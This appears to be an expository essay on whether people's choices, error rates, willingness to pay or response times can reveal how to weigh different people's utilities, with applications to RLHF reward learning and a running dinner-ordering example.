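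Some economists treat the observer's weights as evidence of how the observer compares different people's gains. Karni and Weymark reply that the weights depend on which utility functions we choose to represent each person's preferences, so the choice needs further justification. They justify their own choice, a scale from 0 to 1 for everyone, as a normative judgment. In any case, an assistant is in the observer's position, so it can't learn how to compare Alice's gains with Bob's by studying its own decisions.

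Philosophers disagree about what role such comparisons play in the theorem. *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* describes one view that the premises implicitly assume them and another that they emerge as a surprising conclusion. The paper instead defends Harsanyi's own view, that the theorem supports a broadly utilitarian theory even if nobody's well-being is comparable with anyone else's. Even on that view, an assistant ordering dinner for several people needs particular weights to choose what to order.

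Harsanyi presented the theorem as a defense of utilitarianism, which measures how good an outcome is by the sum of people's well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1976 that the utilities in the theorem might not measure well-being, and John Weymark later formalized the objection. Bob's indifference between a meat-free dish and the coin toss gives the dish a utility of 0.5. But if Bob dislikes risk, the dish might give him a well-being of only 0.25, on a scale where his favorite gives him 1, and he might still like it as much as the coin toss because it carries no risk. Switching to his favorite would then raise his well-being by 0.75, so a utilitarian would order his favorite once λ exceeded 4/3, instead of 2.

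Greaves defends Harsanyi against this objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, arguing that the word "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to use lotteries to make it precise. On this account, the dispute about Bob's 0.5 and 0.25 is largely about what "well-being" means. But Greaves accepts a separate criticism, that the theorem establishes at most a weighted sum of well-being. Even if lotteries settle how Bob's gains compare with each other, they leave open how his gains compare with Alice's.

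### Learning from many people's judgments

Developers of language models face the same problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called annotators choose the response they prefer from each pair. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices by giving each response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that populations with different total welfare can produce identical comparison data. Suppose six of ten annotators prefer one response and four prefer another. If all ten care equally, the first response gives the higher total welfare. If each of the four cares twice as much as each of the six, the votes are the same but the second response gives the higher total, by 8 to 6.

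Pooling annotators' choices hides information even if they are all noisy to the same known degree. Halpern and colleagues note that the probability of choosing a response doesn't rise in proportion to how much better it is. If someone already chooses the better response 99% of the time, caring ten times as much about the difference can hardly raise that rate. So the average of many people's choices doesn't determine their average utility.

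*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows how this can mislead standard reward learning. Some users give an option a utility of 1 relative to a reference option, and the others give it −M. Suppose 70% of users are in the first group and M is 4. The average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so the option is worse than the reference. But users choose it about 52% of the time, so the standard method gives it the higher score. As M grows, the method still favors the option, and the loss to the minority increases without limit.

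Whether this choice is a mistake depends on the relative scale. If a unit of the minority's utility counts for a fifth as much, the average becomes 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.46, and the standard method is right. Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify maximizing average utility, but the theorem doesn't determine which units to average in. They get their units by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy.

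One proposed method correctly ranks options by average utility if people's utilities are symmetric around the average. Whether this assumption holds also depends on the relative scale. Suppose three people's gains from an option are −1, 1 and 3, which are symmetric around their average of 1. If we multiply the first person's utilities by ten, the gains become −10, 1 and 3. They are no longer symmetric and their average is −2, although two of the three people still prefer the option.

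### Protecting the worst-off

When an assistant maximizes a sum of people's utilities, each person's offset changes every dish's total by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which dish has the highest total. The same was true of each hypothesis's offset for the single diner.

But offsets matter if the assistant maximizes the minimum utility, because the minimum depends on who is worse off. With the utilities in the table, the minimum is 0.5 for a meat-free dish and 0 for Bob's favorite, so the assistant orders a meat-free dish. Adding 1 to all of Alice's utilities changes none of her preferences, but it makes the assistant order Bob's favorite. That dish now gives each of them 1, while a meat-free dish gives Alice 2 and Bob 0.5, so its minimum is still 0.5. The decision changes once the constant added to Alice's utilities exceeds 0.5.

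Relative scale affects *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a method developed to protect minorities. The method sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences and trains a separate reward model for each. At every step, it finds the group whose reward model gives the language model's current responses the lowest average score, then trains the language model to raise that score.

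Each reward model learns from comparisons, and the predicted probability of preferring response y to response y′ depends only on r(y) − r(y′). Adding a constant to all of a group's scores therefore leaves every prediction the same. Suppose the average scores are 2 for one group and 1 for another, so the algorithm trains for the second group. A reward model that gave the second group 3 more points for every response would fit its comparisons equally well, but the algorithm would then train for the first group. The data don't determine the constant, so it can depend on details such as the neural network's starting weights.

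The method helped minorities in experiments. In one, 80% of simulated annotators preferred positive movie reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A language model trained with a single reward model wrote positive but long reviews, while one trained with the new method wrote reviews that were both positive and short. In another experiment, one group of users was ten times as large as the other, and a single reward model correctly predicted about 72% of the majority's comparisons but only 42% of the minority's. These results show that a separate reward model can keep a majority's preferences from overriding a small group's, but not that the group with the lowest score is the worst off.

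*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) addresses a different weakness, which is that a small group provides little data for its own reward model. Its method uses everyone's comparisons to learn features that the groups share. In a test with movie reviews where the minority made up 1% of annotators, the minority's average score rose from 0.59 to 0.69. On math problems, the method did better than the earlier one when the minority was 10% or less, but worse when it was 15% or 20%. More data can improve the estimated differences between responses, but comparisons still give no information about the constant.

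Mukherjee and colleagues also present a lemma that would make the constants irrelevant if it were correct. For each group, they define a probability distribution that favors responses with high rewards, and they claim that the worst-off group's distribution has the highest entropy, meaning that it is the most spread out. But adding 10 to all of a group's rewards raises its average reward by 10 and leaves its distribution unchanged, because every response's weight is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels when the distribution is normalized. The group with the lowest average reward can therefore change while the entropies stay the same. The proof mistakenly drops the logarithm of the sum that normalizes each distribution, a term that differs between groups and contains the constant.

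One could remove the constants by measuring each group's gain over a common starting point, such as the language model before training. The algorithm would then help the group that had gained least, which might not be the worst-off group. Comparing the gains would still require a relative scale.

### Watching only first choices

So far, the assistant has known Alice's and Bob's preferences completely. In practice, it may see only their first choices, which don't show how each person's other options compare, as with the commuter who always takes the train. Suppose it knows that λ is 1.5 and has seen Bob order his favorite every night. A meat-free dish could have any utility v below 1 for him. The total is 1 + 1.5v for a meat-free dish and 1.5 for Bob's favorite, so a meat-free dish is best if v is above 1/3. More observation helps here, because the assistant can offer Bob a choice between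 a meat-free dish and various lotteries and find that v is 0.5.

Fickinger and colleagues show how much harm this kind of ignorance can do. In their model, a robot and one or more people repeatedly choose from a fixed set of options, called arms. Each arm gives each person a fixed reward, which that person knows. In every round, the robot either chooses an arm itself or lets one person choose. It sees which arm the person picks but not the reward. The robot's objective is to maximize the average of everyone's rewards, and its regret is the total shortfall over T rounds compared with always choosing the best arm for the group.

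Each person chooses an arm with probability proportional to e^(β·R), where R is the arm's reward for that person and β is their choice precision. Fickinger and colleagues consider the limit as β goes to infinity, in which people always choose one of their best arms. The robot watches for a while and then commits to one arm. With a single person, its regret is zero whatever the rewards are, because the person picks a best arm from the start and the robot can copy that choice. With several people, some rewards make the regret grow at least in proportion to T.

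A case with two people and three arms shows why:

| | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, first case | 0.51 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Person 2, first case | 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Person 1, second case | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2, second case | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In both cases, person 1 always chooses A and person 2 always chooses B, so the robot can't tell the cases apart. In the first case, C is best for the group, averaging 0.49 compared with 0.255 for A or B. If the robot commits to A or B, it loses 0.235 in every round, or 235 over a thousand rounds. In the second case, C is worth nothing to anyone, and the robot loses 0.5 in every round if it commits to C. Any rule for choosing an arm therefore does badly in at least one of the cases.

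The difficulty here is that the robot does not know how much each person values a second choice. Relative scale plays no part in it, because Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's rewards add up to 1 over all the arms, which fixes everyone's units in advance. To draw out more information about second choices, they propose a procedure in which the robot mostly carries out a person's choice only if that person has not chosen the same arm before. This gives people a reason to reveal their whole ranking. In the first case, a ranking shows that C is each person's second choice, but not that C is almost as good as their first choice.

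In RLHF, annotators often give too little information for a similar reason. Halpern and colleagues describe a population in which half the annotators choose one response and half choose the other. They might all be indifferent, or the two halves might have strong, opposite preferences. One comparison per annotator can't distinguish these cases, so a developer who wants to avoid polarizing responses can't tell whether there is a conflict. Two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify how preferences vary across the population, under certain assumptions about the form of people's reward functions.

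## Whether noisy choices reveal the scale

People sometimes pick the option they like less, and they probably do so less often when more is at stake. Someone who picks one dish over another 99% of the time seems to care about the difference more than someone who picks it 60% of the time. If so, the first premise of the argument about λ is false, and people's mistakes might reveal the relative scale.

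### The Boltzmann and Bradley–Terry models

The usual description of such mistakes is the Boltzmann model. A person with utility function u and choice precision β picks option x from a menu with probability

P(x) = e^(β·u(x)) / Σ e^(β·u(y)),

where the sum runs over every option y on the menu. If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they pick a best option more and more reliably. For a menu of two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to train reward models in RLHF:

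P(x over y) = σ(β·(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The quantity β·(u(x) − u(y)) is the log-odds of picking x over y, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of picking x divided by the probability of picking y. Log-odds of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to picking x about 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% of the time. An observer who counts enough choices can work out the log-odds and, if β is known, divide the log-odds by β to get the utility difference.

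The same formula follows from the assumption that people perceive each option's utility with a new random error every time they choose, and pick the option that seems better. Halpern and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to errors with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Here, 1/β measures how widely the errors spread.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the Boltzmann formula from conditions on choice. One condition is that the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on the difference d in their values, not on the other options available. We can write this ratio as ψ(d). Suppose option a is better than b by d₁, and b is better than c by d₂. The ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c, so ψ(d₁)·ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). If better options are also more likely to be chosen, the only solutions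 are ψ(d) = e^(β·d) for some positive β. For example, if a one-point advantage makes an option twice as likely, a two-point advantage makes it four times as likely.

Pitis offers these conditions as a standard for artificial agents and points out that the first fails when options are similar. Suppose a diner picks soup and steak equally often, and the kitchen adds a second soup that tastes the same. The formula predicts that steak's share will fall from a half to a third, but a real diner might still order steak half the time. Even where the conditions hold, they determine only the form of the model and not the value of β, since every positive β satisfies them.

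### What error rates leave open

Suppose Alice picks a meat-free dish over a meat dish 73% of the time, so her log-odds are 1. Bob picks his favorite over a middling dish 82% of the time, so his are 1.5. On their own scales from 0 to 1, Alice's utilities differ by 1 and Bob's by 0.5. To compare these differences, let s_A and s_B be the sizes of Alice's and Bob's full ranges in a common unit, so that λ = s_B/s_A. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

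β_A · s_A · 1 = 1 and β_B · s_B · 0.5 = 1.5.

So β_A·s_A is 1 and β_B·s_B is 3. Dividing the second by the first gives

λ = 3 · β_A/β_B.

If Alice and Bob are equally precise, λ is 3. A meat-free dish then totals 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 and Bob's favorite totals 3, so the assistant orders Bob's favorite. But if Bob is twice as precise as Alice, λ is 1.5. The totals are then 1.75 and 1.5, so the assistant orders a meat-free dish. The best dish changes when Bob is 1.5 times as precise as Alice.

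Bob may choose reliably because dinner matters a great deal to him, or because he reads menus carefully and knows his own taste. Observing more of his choices cannot change the odds between these explanations, because doubling his precision and halving his utilities leaves the probability of every choice the same. If we model his imprecision as random errors, we can infer from his choices how large his utility differences are relative to the spread of his errors, but not either quantity separately.

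Assuming that everyone has the same β is therefore an interpersonal comparison. It implies that if two people each pick one option over another 73% of the time, they gain equally from getting the option they prefer. In the dinner example, this assumption determines what Alice and Bob eat.

Error rates can still narrow the range of λ, and sometimes settle a conflict, if the assistant has knowledge from outside the choices that limits how much people's precision differs. If it knows that Bob's precision is between half and twice Alice's, then λ lies between 1.5 and 6. Different values in that range still lead to different decisions. If Bob's log-odds were 4 instead of 1.5, λ would lie between 4 and 16, and his favorite would win at every value in that range.

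An assistant can also test the model on one person's choices. Suppose Bob's log-odds are 1.5 for choosing his favorite dish over a middling one, and also 1.5 for choosing the middling one over a dish he dislikes. Under the model, his log-odds should be 3 for choosing his favorite over the dish he dislikes, which means picking the favorite 95% of the time. If he picks it only 85% of the time, a single precision does not describe his choices. Passing this test would show that Bob is consistently precise across dishes, but not whether he is more precise than Alice.

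### Alignment research with a shared precision

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how well a language model can serve its users on average when it learns from their comparisons. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and users' tastes can differ in any way, but everyone has the same β. The developers see comparisons from an unlimited number of users, but perhaps only one from each. Distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the trained model achieves, in the worst case, so 1 is perfect.

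Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses. For β = 1 the bound is about 1.08, and for β = 10 it is about 5. They suggest that a plausible β is 4.6, at which a user picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time. The bound is then about 2.34.

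The proof uses a population in which a minority strongly prefers one special response. With β = 4.6, suppose 19% of users value the special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 81% value it at 0 and all others at 0.1. Minority users pick the special response over another 99% of the time, and majority users pick it about 39% of the time, so it wins half of these comparisons overall. The other responses also tie with each other, because every user is indifferent between them. Since every comparison has even odds, the data cannot reveal which response is special. Yet its average utility is about 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. If the majority's 0.1 shrinks toward zero and the minority's share shrinks to keep the odds even, the ratio of these averages approaches the bound.

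This again happens because the probability of a choice doesn't rise in proportion to the utility difference, since σ is steepest at zero and then flattens. When β is close to zero, σ is nearly straight over the relevant range, and the bound is close to 1. At the other extreme, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) points out that choices without errors reveal nothing about how intense a preference is.

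One training method matches the bound. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of responses that wins at least half the time, on average over users, against any other allowed mix. In particular, it does so against the mix with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues bound σ by straight lines to turn this result about wins into one about utility. If A is the average utility of the learned mix and A* that of the best mix, then

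0 ≤ (win rate − ½) ≤ β·(A/4 − ℓ·A*), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

The number 1/4 is the slope of σ at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and β. Rearranging gives A*/A ≤ 1/(4ℓ), which is the lower bound above.

RLHF does worse. When nothing restricts the trained model, RLHF's distortion is at least about β for large β, and at most the square of the bound. In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the original one, and Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Their example has three responses, a, b and c, and almost every comparison involves c. With β = 4.6, suppose 4% of users value b at 1 and the others at 0, while the other 96% value c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0. Response b beats c in 4.9% of comparisons and a beats c in 4.6%, so the reward model gives b a higher score than a. The original model hardly ever writes c, and training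 has to keep c rare, so RLHF is effectively choosing between a and b. It chooses b, which has an average utility of 0.04, although a has an average of about 0.21.

In a 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses that users compare and the responses that the original model writes. In the example, users mostly judge c, which the model almost never produces. Gölz and colleagues had left open the case where the two distributions match. Oko and colleagues prove that RLHF with a limit on the size of the rewards then has a distortion at most proportional to β, which is optimal up to a constant factor. With a mismatch, in a typical setting, the distortion grows roughly as β·B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. They conclude that diverse preferences alone do not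 usually make RLHF break down.

This exchange is about how much utility a method loses when everyone's utilities are already in a common unit, which the shared β supplies. Limiting utilities to the range from 0 to 1 does not supply one, because a user's utilities need not fill the range. If the 19% who love the special response valued it at only 0.1 but chose with ten times the precision of other users, each would still pick it 99% of the time, and every comparison in the data would be just as likely as before. But its average utility would be 0.019, well below the 0.08 of the other responses. So whether a method succeeds by picking it depends on how precisely we assume these users choose.

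Brodkey and colleagues explicitly assume a shared β in their welfare guarantee. Their method varies its responses according to which of several overlapping groups a user belongs to, and it achieves the bound for every group at once. Each group's benchmark is the best single mix of responses for that group. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The guarantee improves when a group's members agree, and the distortion approaches 1 if nearly all of them share a favorite that the method can serve. Relative scale also matters least in that case, because almost nobody has to give anything up for the others. Where members disagree, the group's average still depends on assuming that they are all equally precise.

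### What repetition can cure

If each user answered the same question many times, the population with the special response would no longer look like coin tosses, because a fifth of the users would pick that response 99% of the time and the others 39% of the time. The developers could then estimate each user's utility difference and average the estimates. Gölz and colleagues note that with enough repetition, a shared β and the Bradley–Terry model, one could recover the utilities up to an offset and reach a distortion of 1.

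Such data are scarce. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, give the example of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. A dataset from January 2024 contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Aiyer and Shao study how many times each user must repeat a comparison on the same task to rank language models by average utility. Let Δ be the smallest gap in average utility between any two of the models.

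The obvious method estimates each user's utility difference, cuts off any estimate outside the possible range, and averages the results. The cutoff biases the estimates, and averaging over more users does not remove the bias, so this method needs a number of repetitions proportional to 1/Δ². Aiyer and Shao found methods that work with a number proportional to log(1/Δ). For a gap of Δ = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the number of repetitions from 10,000 to about 5.

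Their methods rely on a way of writing the utility difference as an infinite sum. If a user picks x over y with probability p, then

u(x) − u(y) = (1/β) · [(p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …].

The term p³ is the probability that x wins three comparisons in a row, so three repetitions are enough to estimate it without bias. Similarly, d repetitions are enough to estimate the first d terms, and the remaining terms shrink exponentially as d grows. One version of the method draws the number of repetitions at random for each user and corrects for the draw. In simulations, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per user and task, though it occasionally needed many more.

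Aiyer and Shao also prove that no method can do better than log(1/Δ) in the worst case. The probability of any sequence of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d. So if two populations have the same average p, the same average p², and so on up to pᵈ, they produce identical data. But the log-odds are not a polynomial in p, so their average can be positive in one population and negative in the other.

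The proof assumes that repeated answers are independent. A person who remembers the last answer may simply repeat it, and would then look almost perfectly certain. Even with independent answers, the calculation needs a value for the factor 1/β at the front of the sum, and Aiyer and Shao assume that β is known and the same for everyone. Repetition solves the problem caused by pooling many users' choices. But even if Alice and Bob repeated their choices a million times and the assistant knew their log-odds almost exactly, λ would still be 3 or 1.5, depending on their precision.

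Gölz and colleagues distinguish their result from earlier work, which found that the best policy can be indeterminate when the noise model is unknown. They show that it can also be indeterminate when the noise model is known and users differ. In the dinner example, by contrast, the assistant knows each person's choice probabilities perfectly, so pooling does no harm, but it does not know how the noise compares between the two people.

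### Strong feelings or reliable judgment

Aouad and colleagues show that standard reward learning gives less weight to users who choose consistently. When the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the learned reward function is proportional to a weighted average of users' utility functions. A user's weight is the average of p·(1 − p) over the pairs of responses, where p is the probability that the user picks the first response in a pair. A user who picks each response half the time has a weight of 0.25, while one who picks the same response 99% of the time in every pair has a weight of about 0.01. If a user chooses very consistently, doubling their utilities roughly halves their weight, so caring more gives them almost no extra influence.

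Their remedy, the sign estimator, assumes, as mentioned earlier, that users' utilities are symmetric around the average. If they are, the response with the higher average utility wins more than half the time. The method therefore trains a reward model to predict which response in each pair wins the majority of comparisons, and scores it by the number of wrong predictions rather than by how well it fits the percentages. In an experiment with simulated users modeled on real people, the sign estimator disagreed with the population's average preferences in 8% of cases, compared with 12% for the standard method. It also reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63 to 41 degrees.

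The argument for the sign estimator would still hold if users differed in precision, as long as a user's precision was unrelated to the direction in which their taste departed from the average. But the argument needs the symmetry to hold in the common unit, so the method still depends on the relative scale.

Aouad and colleagues find it undesirable to discount the users who "care most strongly (or have the most informed opinion)". But caring strongly and being well informed support different weights. A utilitarian should count a large gain for a user who is consistent because the outcome matters a great deal to them, but a user who is consistent because they have looked at the responses more carefully may gain no more than anyone else.

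Some models estimate a separate precision for each person. In *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) combine judgments about questions such as how hard a delivery route is. The probability that annotator i ranks route x above route y is F(γ_i·(s(x) − s(y))), where γ_i is that annotator's precision, F is a curve such as σ, and the scores s are the same for everyone. If one courier picks the harder of two routes with log-odds of 2 and another does so with log-odds of 1, the first must be twice as precise, because both are judging the same difference. The overall unit is still undetermined, and fixing the average precision at 1 sets it. Xie and colleagues prove that estimating the precisions gives more accurate scores than treating all annotators as equally reliable, provided that their reliability varies.

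The model can separate precision from scale because its judges share scores, but Alice and Bob don't, since a meat-free dish really is better for Alice and Bob's favorite really is better for him. If the model gave each person a separate utility function, it would again identify only the product of γ_i and that person's scale. Bob's consistency would therefore be attributed to reliability if the modeler assumed shared scores, but to strong preferences if the modeler assumed a shared precision.

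### Measuring precision separately

An experimenter could try to measure precision with a task where the stakes are known. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues gave people a reward function and asked them to act as if they wanted to maximize it. Because the researchers knew the reward, they could estimate β from each person's mistakes. They used four such reward functions and asked for feedback five times on each. They then used the estimated β to learn an unknown reward function from the same person's behavior.

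Until then, most researchers had set β to 1 or another fixed value. Ghosal and colleagues found that estimating β improved reward learning in simulations and with real people. They also found that it is safer to set β too low than too high. An assistant that overestimates a person's precision treats mistakes as deliberate and becomes confident in the wrong reward function, while underestimating it makes the assistant slower to become confident.

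The same procedure could calibrate Alice against Bob only with two further assumptions. Suppose each of them plays a game for points, and Bob is twice as precise per point. To conclude that λ is 1.5, the assistant would have to assume that a point in the game motivates Alice and Bob equally, which is another interpersonal comparison. It would also have to assume that the ratio of their precisions is the same at dinner as in the game, which might not hold if Bob is good at games but careless about food.

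There is reason to doubt the second assumption. Ghosal and colleagues argue that precision should depend on the task and the kind of feedback, since guiding a robot through a whole task can be much harder than saying which of two attempts was better. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) uses a model in which ratings and comparisons can differ in accuracy, citing experimental findings from 2020 and 2024. If one person's precision changes between two ways of answering, a difference between two people's error rates may reflect how each of them copes with the task. Other evidence, such as decision times, would need its own assumption linking it to strength of preference.

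### Just noticeable differences as a unit

One could measure how much something matters by the product of precision and scale, without trying to separate the two. This idea is much older than reward learning. Psychologists call the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can reliably detect a just noticeable difference, and in 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed treating the smallest perceptible increase in pleasure as equal for everyone.

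In the Bradley–Terry model, the proposal could count a difference as just noticeable if the person picks the better option 75% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of about 1.1. Alice's preference for a meat-free dish is then worth 1/1.1, or about 0.9 just noticeable differences. Bob's full range, from the dish he dislikes to his favorite, is worth 3/1.1, or about 2.7. The ratio is 3, the same λ as under equal precision. Choosing another threshold, such as 90%, would change both numbers by the same factor. This unit therefore has a definite value that the assistant can learn from choices, but it is still an open question whether it measures what ought to count.

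In 1952, Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz proposed a version without probabilities. Each person can distinguish only a limited number of levels of preference, and moving up one level counts the same for everyone. If the dishes on the menu show every level that Alice and Bob can distinguish, Alice has two and Bob has three. Changing from a meat-free dish to Bob's favorite moves Alice down one level and Bob up one, so the two dishes tie. If Bob could distinguish another level between the meat-free dish and his favorite, the change would move him up two levels and his favorite would win.

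Real choices show which differences a person fails to notice, as well as the ranking that textbook economics takes from them. *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2019) argues that choices therefore contain enough information for interpersonal comparisons. An earlier version, *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016), explains that these limits on perception single out an almost unique utility function for each person. The resulting social welfare function is a weighted sum, in which each person's weight is the inverse of their just noticeable difference. This is the same as dividing each person's utility by their just noticeable difference and giving everyone equal weight.

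The obvious objection is that people who tell options apart more reliably get more weight. Suppose Bob is tired and picks his favorite over a middling dish only 68% of the time, so his log-odds fall from 1.5 to 0.75. His weight relative to Alice's falls from 3 to 1.5, and the assistant now orders a meat-free dish. But Bob may enjoy his favorite as much as before and just be reading the menu less carefully. Anyone who is distracted or finds it hard to express a choice would also get less weight. Someone who never made a mistake would have infinite log-odds and so unlimited weight, which gives people a reason to feign certainty.

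A utilitarian could accept part of this. If Bob's finer palate means he experiences more distinct degrees of pleasure, perhaps he does have more to gain from a good dinner. In *An argument for utilitarianism*, Ng and Singer (1990) defend just noticeable differences as a unit against objections about unequal incomes and unequal capacities for enjoyment. The argument they defend begins with a principle about majorities, which implies that if one of two people notices an improvement and the other notices no change, the change is good for society.

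Suppose a change raises Alice by slightly more than one just noticeable difference and lowers Bob by slightly less than one. Only Alice notices, so the change is an improvement. If the change instead raises Alice by slightly less than one and lowers Bob by slightly more, only Bob notices, so reversing it is an improvement. At the boundary between these cases, one of Alice's just noticeable differences must be worth exactly one of Bob's. A series of such exchanges extends this one-to-one rate to larger gains and losses, which gives an unweighted sum.

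The conclusion follows from the principle, but the principle already assumes a comparison between Alice's utility and Bob's. Under it, a gain Alice can just notice outweighs any loss Bob cannot notice, however much that loss harms him. Repeating the exchange twenty times could harm Bob a great deal, even if he noticed none of the steps. Someone who thinks Bob's unnoticed losses might be larger than Alice's noticed gains has no reason to accept the first step.

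Argenziano and Gilboa offer a different defense, that the resulting weights match common moral intuitions. Weber's law, a finding about perception from 1834, may illustrate what they mean. Under this law, the just noticeable difference in a stimulus is a fixed percentage of its size. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that the just noticeable difference is then constant on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the same law held for money, with a threshold of 2%. An extra $1,000 would be worth one just noticeable difference to someone with $50,000 and about 35 to someone with $1,000. If we added up just noticeable differences, we would then give the money to the poorer person, as most people would.

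This result depends on both people having the same 2% threshold. If the richer person kept careful accounts and noticed changes of 0.05%, the $1,000 would be worth about 40 just noticeable differences to them, and the sum would be higher if they received it. The intuition about rich and poor therefore supports the unit only when people are similarly good at noticing differences, but the objection concerns cases where they are not.

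Even one person's just noticeable differences may not be equal in the relevant sense. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* asks what grounds someone could have for concluding that the step from no weight to a barely noticeable weight feels as large as the next noticeable step. The same question arises for pleasure. For one person, we can compare the count of noticeable steps with choices between lotteries. If Bob could distinguish three steps between the dish he dislikes and a middling dish but only one between the middling dish and his favorite, the count would put the middling dish at 0.75 of his range, while his indifference between that dish and the coin toss puts it at 0.5. No choice between lotteries provides such a check across two people, so nothing in their behavior would show that a noticeable step means more to Alice than to Bob.

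## Whether money, speed, sacrifice or self-report reveals the scale

Error rates can't determine λ because a change in Bob's precision can hide a change in his utilities. Other kinds of evidence can be tested the same way. Suppose all of Bob's utilities doubled in the common unit while Alice's stayed the same. If some other unknown fact about the people involved could change so that the assistant saw exactly the same data, the data can't determine λ without an assumption about that fact.

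### Willingness to pay

Suppose Alice would pay up to $10 for a meat-free dish instead of Bob's favorite, and Bob would pay up to $30 for his favorite instead of the meat-free dish. An assistant that adds up dollars would order Bob's favorite.

For small sums, the most a person will pay equals the utility they gain divided by the utility of one dollar to them. Let m_A and m_B be the utility of a dollar to Alice and to Bob in a common unit. Alice's gain is then 10·m_A, which is her full range, and Bob's is 30·m_B, which is half of his. So

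λ = 60·m_B / (10·m_A) = 6·m_B/m_A.

If a dollar matters equally to Alice and Bob, λ is 6 and Bob's favorite is best. But suppose Alice earns $20,000 a year, Bob earns $100,000, and the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to income. A dollar is then worth five times as much to Alice, so λ is 1.2. This is below 2, so the assistant should order a meat-free dish.

The correction for income depends on the assumption that Alice's and Bob's utilities are the same multiple of the logarithm of income. If a person's utility is any multiple of that logarithm, the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to their income. The assistant could check whether each person's utility is logarithmic by offering gambles over income, but it would not learn the multiples, k_A for Alice and k_B for Bob. Then λ is 1.2·k_B/k_A, and Bob's favorite is best again if k_B is more than 5/3 of k_A.

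Willingness to pay does not reveal the scale of Bob's utilities. Doubling all of them also doubles what a dollar is worth to him, so he would still pay $30. Fickinger and colleagues mention this problem for voting schemes where people pay to show how strongly they feel, and note that unequal wealth makes it worse.

### Response times

People usually take longer to choose between options they value almost equally, so they spend the most time on the choices where they have least to gain. Many psychologists think this is because a person gathers noisy evidence about the options until it favors one of them strongly enough, which takes longer when the difference in value is small. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes the pattern with a chronometric function c. A person who perceives a utility difference v at the moment of choice takes time c(|v|) to decide, and c falls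 as |v| rises.

They use this function to solve a problem about one person. Suppose someone picks x over y 60% of the time. The person might perceive x as better by 1 in those cases and y as better by 3 in the other 40%. The average difference is then 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so y is better on average even though the person usually picks x. Choice frequencies can't rule this out unless we assume the shape of the error distribution, but response times can, because in this case the person would choose y faster than x.

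Let p be the probability of picking x, and let F_x(t) and F_y(t) be the proportions of x-choices and y-choices that take at most time t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x is at least as good as y on average if

p·F_x(t) ≥ (1 − p)·F_y(t) for every t.

The condition is that, whatever the time limit, the person picks x within it at least as often as y. Decisions within a given time are those where |v| is at least some amount d, so the condition means that v ≥ d is at least as likely as v ≤ −d for every d. The average of v is the integral over d of the first probability minus the second, so it can't be negative. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) reports that slightly more than 60% of the inconsistent choices in one existing dataset reveal a preference in this way.

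If the errors are symmetric, response times also measure how strong a preference is. Suppose Bob picks his favorite over a meat-free dish 80% of the time, and let m be the average of the utility difference v. In the other 20% of cases v is below 0, so by symmetry v is above 2m in another 20%. Those are the fastest quarter of the times he picks his favorite. The longest response time in that quarter is therefore c(2m), which is lower when m is larger. In general, if someone picks an option a fraction p of the time, the cutoff is the longest response time among the fastest (1 − p)/p of those choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this cutoff to predict choices they have not observed. If someone picks z over x slowly and z over y quickly by this measure, the person prefers x to y.

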